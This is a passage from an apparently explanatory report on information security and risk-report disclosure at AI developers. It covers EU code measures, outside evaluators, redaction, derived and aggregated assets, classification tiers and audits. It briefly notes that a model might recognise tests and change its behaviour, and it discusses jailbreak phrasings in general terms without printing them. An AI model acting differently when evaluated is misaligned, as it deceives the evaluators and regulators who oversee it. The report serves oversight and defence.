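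The developer can also act before the score reaches 20. Samwald and colleagues require companies to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, partly to allow for weaknesses in the assessment. If the developer added its safeguards at 12, small errors near 20 would no longer matter.

None of these controls helps if the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. A second team would get the same misleading answers, and the software would still sign them. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly over this possibility, because it thought Claude might recognise artificial scenarios, which would weaken the evidence that the model had no dangerous goals.

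### Sharing with regulators and outside evaluators

A company that has signed the EU code can't keep all its analyses to itself. Before it puts a model on the market, it has to send the EU's AI Office a report, and it must produce further documents on request. Samwald and colleagues set out the contents in three measures:

- **Measure 7.3:** all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, how the company obtained them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must add any other transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.
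- **Measure 7.5:** information about material changes in the risk landscape. Examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models, and a summary of architectures that materially advance the state of the art.
- **Measure 10.1:** detailed descriptions of the architecture, the evaluations and the safeguards. The company keeps these for at least ten years after release and hands them over if the AI Office asks.

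The random samples can be dangerous. If one pathogen transcript in 20 contains usable instructions, five random ones will include at least one such transcript about 23 per cent of the time. The developer should protect every such bundle as though it contained instructions, because checking the samples and replacing the worst would defeat the purpose of random selection.

Measure 7.5 calls for descriptions and summaries, so a company can probably explain what a new scaling law implies without sending every data point behind it. The company can keep the fuller architecture description under Measure 10.1 in its own secure storage until the AI Office requests it, which may well happen now that the Commission can enforce such requests.

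The company may redact the report it sends to the AI Office only where national security law requires it. It can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, but it must still promptly send an interim version. That version includes the Measure 7.5 material, so the delay doesn't postpone sharing discoveries about scaling and architecture.

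The code lets the AI Office specify a "sufficiently secure channel" for the report. Ordinary email would be a poor choice, because copies would remain in several mailboxes. It would be better to encrypt the file so that only named officials can open it, with the sender confirming the officials' keys by another route, such as a phone call to a known number. A secure channel protects the file only in transit. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the information to be kept confidential after it arrives, but the code does not specify which class of attacker the AI Office must be able to stop.

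The code also requires independent evaluators for most new models that could be riskier than earlier ones. The evaluators may need the model's internal values, past test results and the version with the fewest safeguards. Besides checking the evaluators' security, the company has to consider the risks of giving them deeper access.

For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave the evaluator METR an unredacted risk report, a draft of its internal review of that report, written answers and interviews with important employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. An evaluator that works with four rivals may hold material that a spy would otherwise have to steal from each of them separately. In February 2026, METR published an outline of how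 it protects confidential information. A developer should ask any evaluator for the details of its protections.

A copy outside the company needs the same tier of controls as the original. The contract with the recipient should name the permitted readers, forbid forwarding, set a deletion date and require prompt notice of any break-in. A hidden mark in each copy can help trace a leak.

The developer can let evaluators read the most sensitive pages on its own machines instead of sending them a copy. It must not use this arrangement to monitor their work. The code forbids companies to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of evaluators' test runs without permission, so the developer should log who opened a document but not the test runs.

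When evaluators test a model after release, the code generally lets a company delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. It allows longer delays in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. A developer should therefore plan to fix most weak safeguards within six weeks of hearing about them.

### The cost of too much secrecy

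A company can easily restrict an analysis too tightly. An employee may be blamed for a leak after sharing a sensitive report, but is unlikely to be blamed for restricting it, even if an engineer never learns about a flaw as a result. Bad news is also tempting to restrict, because a result that would embarrass the company can look much like one that would endanger the public if disclosed.

The eleven phrasings that get past the imaginary developer's safeguards show the trade-off. Suppose each engineer who reads them has a 10 per cent chance of seeing how to block them all. The chance that at least one engineer does so is 41 per cent with five readers and 88 per cent with 20. On Dean's assumption that 0.5 per cent of staff are spies, expanding the group from five to 20 also raises the chance that it includes a spy from 2.5 to 9.5 per cent. The larger group is probably the better choice, because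 the phrasings lose most of their value to a thief once they are blocked.

Boards and auditors need internal analyses to check what managers tell them. The EU code requires companies to give the people responsible for managing systemic risks access to appropriate information. Anthropic sends its risk reports and the internal feedback on them to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

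Anthropic's policy on staff access shows how hard it is to decide how many employees should see a sensitive analysis. The company used to promise the unredacted report to all employees with regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest of those with regular clearance. Anthropic explained that some information might be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows.

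This is a reasonable compromise, but 200 is a large group for a dangerous secret. If Dean is right, a group that size probably includes a spy, so working instructions for a weapon should not be in a document with that many readers. Who the 200 are matters more than the number, because Anthropic expects them to object if the public version leaves out something important, and they are more likely to do so if the group includes people who didn't help write the report.

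Whistleblowers need access to internal analyses and a safe way to report what they find. RAND's insight levels include protected reporting channels from ISL2 upwards. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, with at least one option being an executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The EU code lists not retaliating against people who take safety evidence to the authorities as a sign of a healthy risk culture. Since ISL3 has employees sign a confidentiality agreement for each compartment, the developer should state in every agreement that it doesn't prevent them from showing the compartment's contents to a competent regulator.

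People outside the company see much less. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) criticised the EU code for requiring public summaries only under limited conditions. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, Anthropic's risk reports make the company more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting.

Some findings are too dangerous to circulate in full. Suppose an analysis finds eleven phrasings of a request that defeat a model's safeguards. A director deciding whether to release the model needs to know that these phrasings exist, how much harm they could do and whether anyone has fixed the safeguards, but does not need the wording. The director then depends on someone else's summary, so an independent person should compare it with the full document.

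METR reviewed the five redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, four made to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. It considered what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the public's interest outweighed the company's, and whether anything removed mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR thought that publishing the passages would not significantly improve public understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. It also found that one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive.

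This is good evidence that a company can redact a report without misleading the public, but weak evidence about companies in general, because Anthropic volunteered for the review. METR's later report on four developers found that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions, but those developers had also volunteered.

### One report in three versions

The imaginary developer can apply all this to its report on the pathogen tests. It writes a public summary, an internal version for its 200 researchers and the relevant managers, and a restricted annex for about 20 named people, rather than giving the whole report one label.

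| Subject | Public summary | Internal version | Restricted annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen tests | The model helps with one step in dangerous biological work | It completed 31 of 100 tasks, compared with 12 for the previous model | Tasks and transcripts |
| Safeguards | They block most dangerous requests, but testers found ways past them | Eleven phrasings succeeded; which engineers are repairing the flaws, and by when | The phrasings |
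| Next model | It will probably be more capable | It will probably need stronger safeguards, so work should start now | Expected dates, the fitted curve and its data |
| Reliability | Number of tasks, and whether outsiders re-ran them | Both sets of scores, the settings and known faults | Signed raw answers |
| Omissions | How many there are, with a short reason for each | Where each item is, and who can approve access | None |

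Once published, the public summary needs protection only against tampering. The internal version gets ISL2, and the developer should assume it might leak because so many people read it. The annex gets ISL3, and the developer divides it into two parts with separate lists of readers, because an engineer repairing the safeguards needs the phrasings but not the scaling curve, while someone planning the next training run needs the curve but not the transcripts. A list of unpatched server flaws belongs only in the security team's own Critical file.

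At least one director and the outside evaluator can read the whole annex. The internal version includes the annex's hash, so other directors can confirm that the evaluator checked the same annex the summary describes. The separate report that the code requires gives the AI Office the scores, the random samples and an account of the safeguards' limitations. The developer can probably describe those limitations without listing the phrasings, but it must be ready to answer further questions.

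Before publication, the evaluator considers whether someone who read only the public summary could reasonably judge the level of risk. Anthropic uses a similar test to decide whether a report is "significantly redacted". Its policy requires an outside review of such a report only if the report covers a model that passes Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The imaginary developer could sensibly apply the test to every major release. If the summary failed, the developer would publish more or ask the evaluator to publish an opinion on the omitted material.

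The developer reviews the annex again when the engineers finish their repairs. If the phrasings no longer work on any version of the model in use, the developer can move them to the internal version, where other teams can use them to test new safeguards. The transcripts stay in the annex because repairing the model does not make their instructions less dangerous.

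## Assets that reveal one another, and keeping tiers correct

The imaginary developer rated the eight assets in its register one at a time, but a thief can sometimes work out one asset from another. A harmless-looking file may be a *derived asset*, meaning that someone can recover or infer all or part of a more sensitive secret from it. Ratings also go out of date, and people in a hurry get some of them wrong.

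### How one asset gives away another

A weights file consists of large tables of numbers. The count and shapes of the tables show how many layers the model has and how wide each one is, so anyone who opens the file can work out much of the architecture. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind a model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, but other techniques leave little trace. For example, the month-two trick changes the order of the training data, and a thief would probably struggle to infer that order from the weights.

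This link matters most for weak models. The small research checkpoint is rated Basic because better models are free to download. But if it shares an unpublished architecture with the frontier model, stealing it is an easy way to learn the design. The developer can test how much the checkpoint reveals by giving it to a good engineer who has never seen the recipe and asking her to write down everything she can work out in a week.

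A thief can use a stolen recipe to produce a comparable model only with enough computing to train one. A rival with a fifth of the necessary computing can't do so today. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. A rival whose computing grew at that rate could use the recipe in a year, when it may still be valuable. The developer should therefore consider how much computing the likely thief will have while the recipe remains valuable, as well as how much it has now.

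A scaling fit can disclose part of the recipe too. A chart of error against computing shows only how efficient the developer's methods are, but the training runs behind the chart might look like this:

| Model size | Training data | Relative computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 80 billion tokens | 1 |
| 4 billion weights | 160 billion tokens | 4 |
| 8 billion weights | 320 billion tokens | 16 |

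The table of runs shows that the developer uses 40 tokens per weight at every model size, and so doubles both the model and the data whenever it quadruples its computing. If that ratio is an important unpublished discovery, the table belongs in the same tier as the recipe, while the chart can stay Restricted.

A row label in a table of ablation results may be enough to reveal a technique. The row "Without hardest-last ordering: 9 per cent more errors" discloses both the month-two trick and its value. The developer can replace the label with a codeword, but must then protect the list that matches codewords to techniques. Failed experiments also need care. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues coded their expert discussions, their definition of insights as ideas included "the importance of knowing what does not work".

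### Small pieces that add up

Three Basic documents could also give away the month-two trick. One is a ticket for the data team to score every file for difficulty, another is a log showing the order in which the cluster loaded the files, and the third is a budget memo showing that training now needs a third less computing. None explains the trick, but a rival's researcher who read all three might guess it.

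The UK Government's *Guidance 1.5* (2023), written for security advisers, describes two forms of *aggregation*. Information can become more valuable because there is a lot of it, or because someone can link one piece to another.

Nobody can check every combination, since even 200 documents form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million sets of three. It is more practical for the developer to start from its ten most sensitive secrets. For each one, it can ask the people who know the secret which facts would let an expert guess the rest, then keep at least one of those facts out of general circulation. In this case it could restrict the cluster log.

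The collection needs its own rating, but the items in it do not all need a higher one. According to the UK Government, combining data will not usually change the classification of the parts, nor should the whole usually need a higher classification than its parts, but a new dataset created by linking them may need a higher classification. The developer can therefore leave the ticket and the memo in the Basic tier while treating a folder that holds all three documents as Critical.

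Some collections form without anyone planning them, such as backups, search indexes, abandoned code repositories and the asset register, from which a thief could learn what to steal and why. ISL3's monitoring of transfers between compartments can catch someone who builds a collection deliberately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest that software assemble a job's sensitive components only when the job runs, and remove or restrict the assembled version afterwards, so fewer complete copies exist.

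### AI assistants

An internal AI assistant can combine information from different documents for anyone who asks. Limiting the assistant to its user's access, as with coding assistants, works if it looks up documents when the user asks a question.

In a group chat, the assistant should draw only on documents that every member may read, because they will all see the answer. If the developer trained the assistant on the documents, this restriction is unreliable because the information is in the assistant's weights. The developer should instead limit access to people cleared for everything in the training data, or train a separate assistant for each compartment.

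Permission checks don't prevent aggregation, because an assistant that reads only Basic documents could still connect the ticket, the log and the memo, much faster than a person could. The records it keeps of its conversations form another collection.

A developer can test the barriers by planting a distinctive false fact in each compartment and questioning the assistant from accounts that lack access to it. If the false fact appears in an answer, the barrier has failed. To test for aggregation, a small team with only Basic access can spend a week trying to reconstruct a real secret using the assistant.

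### Rating linked assets and shared systems

Three rules follow from these links:

- A derived asset takes the tier of whatever a likely thief could recover from it.
- A collection gets its own rating, based on what someone could learn from the whole.
- A shared system takes the highest rating of anything it holds.

The first rule allows lower-tier summaries like the one Dr Chen received, as long as nobody can work out the techniques from them.

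The rule for shared systems comes from NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 200, 2006), which calls it the *high-water mark*. A system takes the highest grade of any information on it, separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The highest of those three grades becomes the system's overall level, which determines the set of controls the agency starts from.

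A server that held only the benchmark table would be rated low for confidentiality and moderate for integrity, so its overall level would be at least moderate. NIST combines the grades because a failure in one respect usually leads to failures in the others. For example, an intruder who can alter a list of authorised readers can add himself to it.

CNSS (2014), the committee that sets rules for US national security systems, does not adopt the high-water mark from FIPS 200 and keeps the grades for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate. This probably suits an AI developer better, for the same reason that a single grade suited the benchmark table badly. The developer can still take the highest grade for each aim without combining the three into one.

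The high-water mark can bring back uniform controls for assets of different sensitivity. If all eight assets in the register shared one drive, the whole drive would be Critical, although only three of the assets are. Larger collections are more likely to reach the top tier. If one document in 100 is Critical and people file documents at random, a drive with 20 documents has an 18 per cent chance of holding at least one Critical document, and a drive with 300 has a 95 per cent chance.

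Connections between systems make it harder to keep tiers correct. Route Fifty's *When systems are connected, can any be called low impact?* (2009) asked whether anyone could still rate one system lower than another as the barriers between them became more porous. FIPS 200 rates a system by the information on it, so an administrator's laptop with no sensitive files could be rated low even if it could unlock the weights. The developer should also consider what each system can reach or control. Two networks that share a login server are not really separate, because an intruder who takes over the server can enter both.

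### What separation costs

Tiers therefore save money only if the developer keeps assets of different tiers on separate systems. Separate systems cost money to run and slow down work that crosses between them.

As an invented example, suppose working under Critical rules costs $50,000 per researcher a year in equipment and lost time, Restricted rules cost $10,000, and each extra system costs $2 million. Putting all 200 researchers on one Critical system would cost $10 million. If only the 30 who need the recipe use that system and the other 170 use a Restricted one, the cost falls to $5.2 million, including the extra system. Separating the groups is worthwhile unless transfers between them waste more than $4.8 million a year.

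Further separation may not be worth the cost. If 100 of the 170 could work under Basic rules at $2,000 each, moving them would save $800,000 but require another $2 million system. A developer with three tiers might therefore reasonably run only two research networks and give some Basic work more protection than it needs.

At the highest level, separation can limit what kinds of training are possible. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts the most sensitive models in *weight enclaves*, isolated areas inside a research network that has no outside connections. Training, tuning and interpretability work take place inside the enclaves, where only tested and signed code can run, while experiments run by AI models take place in the wider network.

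Each enclave must be in a single facility, and any transfer above its outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They speculatively suggest that sites could exchange training updates by physical media once a day. If a training step takes ten seconds, sites that could otherwise combine their results after every step, or 8,640 times a day, would do so once. The draft lists the security of long-distance connections as an open question, so the restriction may change.

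### When to move an asset

NIST guidance, reproduced in *RA-2 Security Categorization*, calls for revisiting ratings throughout a system's life. Fixed review dates are useful, but some events should prompt an immediate review.

| Event | Usual effect on the tier | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Down for whatever is now public | Whether the paper omits settings or data that a rival would still need |
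| Independent discovery | Down, once several rivals have the technique | Whether criminals or states without it could still do harm |
| Stronger public model | Down for older weights | Whether the public model is also better at the dangerous task, and whether any secret technique would make it more dangerous |
| Capability jump | Up for the weights, and for transcripts and safeguard findings | Whether earlier checkpoints have the same ability |
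| Staff departure | Often none, but up if a stronger attacker becomes likely | What the person knew, and who could now use it |

A stronger public model makes a developer's old weights less valuable to a thief, but it may make the theft of an inference trick more dangerous, because the thief could apply the trick to the better model.

An employee's departure changes who might learn a secret, though not the harm it could do. Under ISL2's exit procedures, the company promptly ends the leaver's access, recovers devices, confirms that no company data remains in personal accounts and reminds the leaver of any confidentiality agreement. The developer should then review the secrets that person knew. If she joins a company with a large cluster and close ties to a foreign state, she could tell it which documents are worth stealing, so a scaling fit that was Restricted might need to become Critical.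 If her new employer is soon using a technique she knew, the developer has probably lost its advantage over that rival, and full protection may no longer be justified.

A change to one asset can affect the ratings of others. When the inference trick moves from Basic to Critical, the test results that describe it and any assistant trained on the notes have to move too. The developer can find these assets more easily by adding a column to the register that lists what each asset reveals. The column is equally useful when a tier falls. For example, if the developer publishes the month-two trick, it can lower the rating of the cluster log, but not of an ablation table that also names two unpublished techniques.

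### Auditing the tiers

An audit shows whether people are applying the tiers correctly. The developer draws a random sample of documents and hides their labels. Two reviewers who know the rules rate each document independently, and a third settles any disagreement. The developer then compares these ratings with the original labels and counts how many labels were too low and how many were too high.

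Suppose the reviewers find that 14 of 200 documents have too low a tier. The estimated error rate is

14 / 200 = 7 per cent

A different sample would probably have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 11 per cent. If the developer has 50,000 documents, probably between about 2,100 and 5,700 of them have too little protection.

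Small changes from year to year mean little with a sample this size. If next year's audit found eight such documents instead of 14, the drop could easily be due to chance. Even if it found none, the true error rate could still be about 1.5 per cent, or 750 documents.

The error rate also doesn't reflect how much harm each mistake could do. One misfiled recipe could do more damage than a hundred misfiled memos, yet it counts as only one error. Random sampling is also a poor way to find the recipe. If five of the 50,000 documents are misfiled copies of it, a sample of 200 has only about a 2 per cent chance of including one.

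The developer should therefore search directly for its most important secrets, using distinctive phrases, settings and codewords from each. It can also sample more heavily where those secrets are likely to be. If the five copies are among 1,000 documents written by the training team, a sample of 100 from that group has about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one. The developer would have to adjust for the uneven sampling before estimating the error rate for the whole company.

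Document audits miss conversations and habits. ISL3 includes random checks of workspaces, devices and how staff handle sensitive material, and the company tracks the results over time. At ISL4, independent assessors try to get around the boundaries of each compartment. The UK Government requires spot checks of top-secret documents and an annual count to confirm that none is missing.

### Signs that the scheme is failing

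A steady drift towards the top tier is a bad sign. Staff may choose the highest label to avoid blame, and auditors encourage this if they count only the labels that are too low. Automatic labelling can have the same effect. Suppose 5 per cent of documents are Critical, each new document draws on three existing ones, and software gives it the highest label among them. About 14 per cent of the next generation will be Critical, then 37 per cent, then 75 per cent, even if most contain nothing sensitive. Someone who understands the material needs the authority to lower an inherited label, and should record the reason.

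Rating assets too high weakens the protection of real secrets, because more people then need Critical access to do ordinary work. If the number of people with access grows from 30 to 120, the chance that at least one is a spy rises from 14 to 45 per cent at Dean's assumed rate.

Routine exceptions are another warning sign. FIPS 200 lets agencies depart from the standard controls under NIST's tailoring guidance, and at ISL4 a company can let sensitive data go to a normally forbidden destination if it logs the exemption. But if a manager has approved all of the last 50 requests to move data between two teams, the approval step probably only adds delay. The developer should check whether those teams belong in the same compartment, whether the data's tier is too high, or whether the manager is approving requests without reading them.

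The most dangerous sign is work moving to unapproved channels, because the developer can no longer see what people share. If an official transfer takes two days and a message on a personal phone takes ten seconds, some researchers will use the phone. The UK Government tells departments to set up their ordinary office software so that sharing a link through official channels is easier than attaching the document to an email. An AI developer can apply the same principle and measure how long its approved transfers take. If two teams are working on the same training run but have made no official transfers for a month, the developer should find out how they are communicating.
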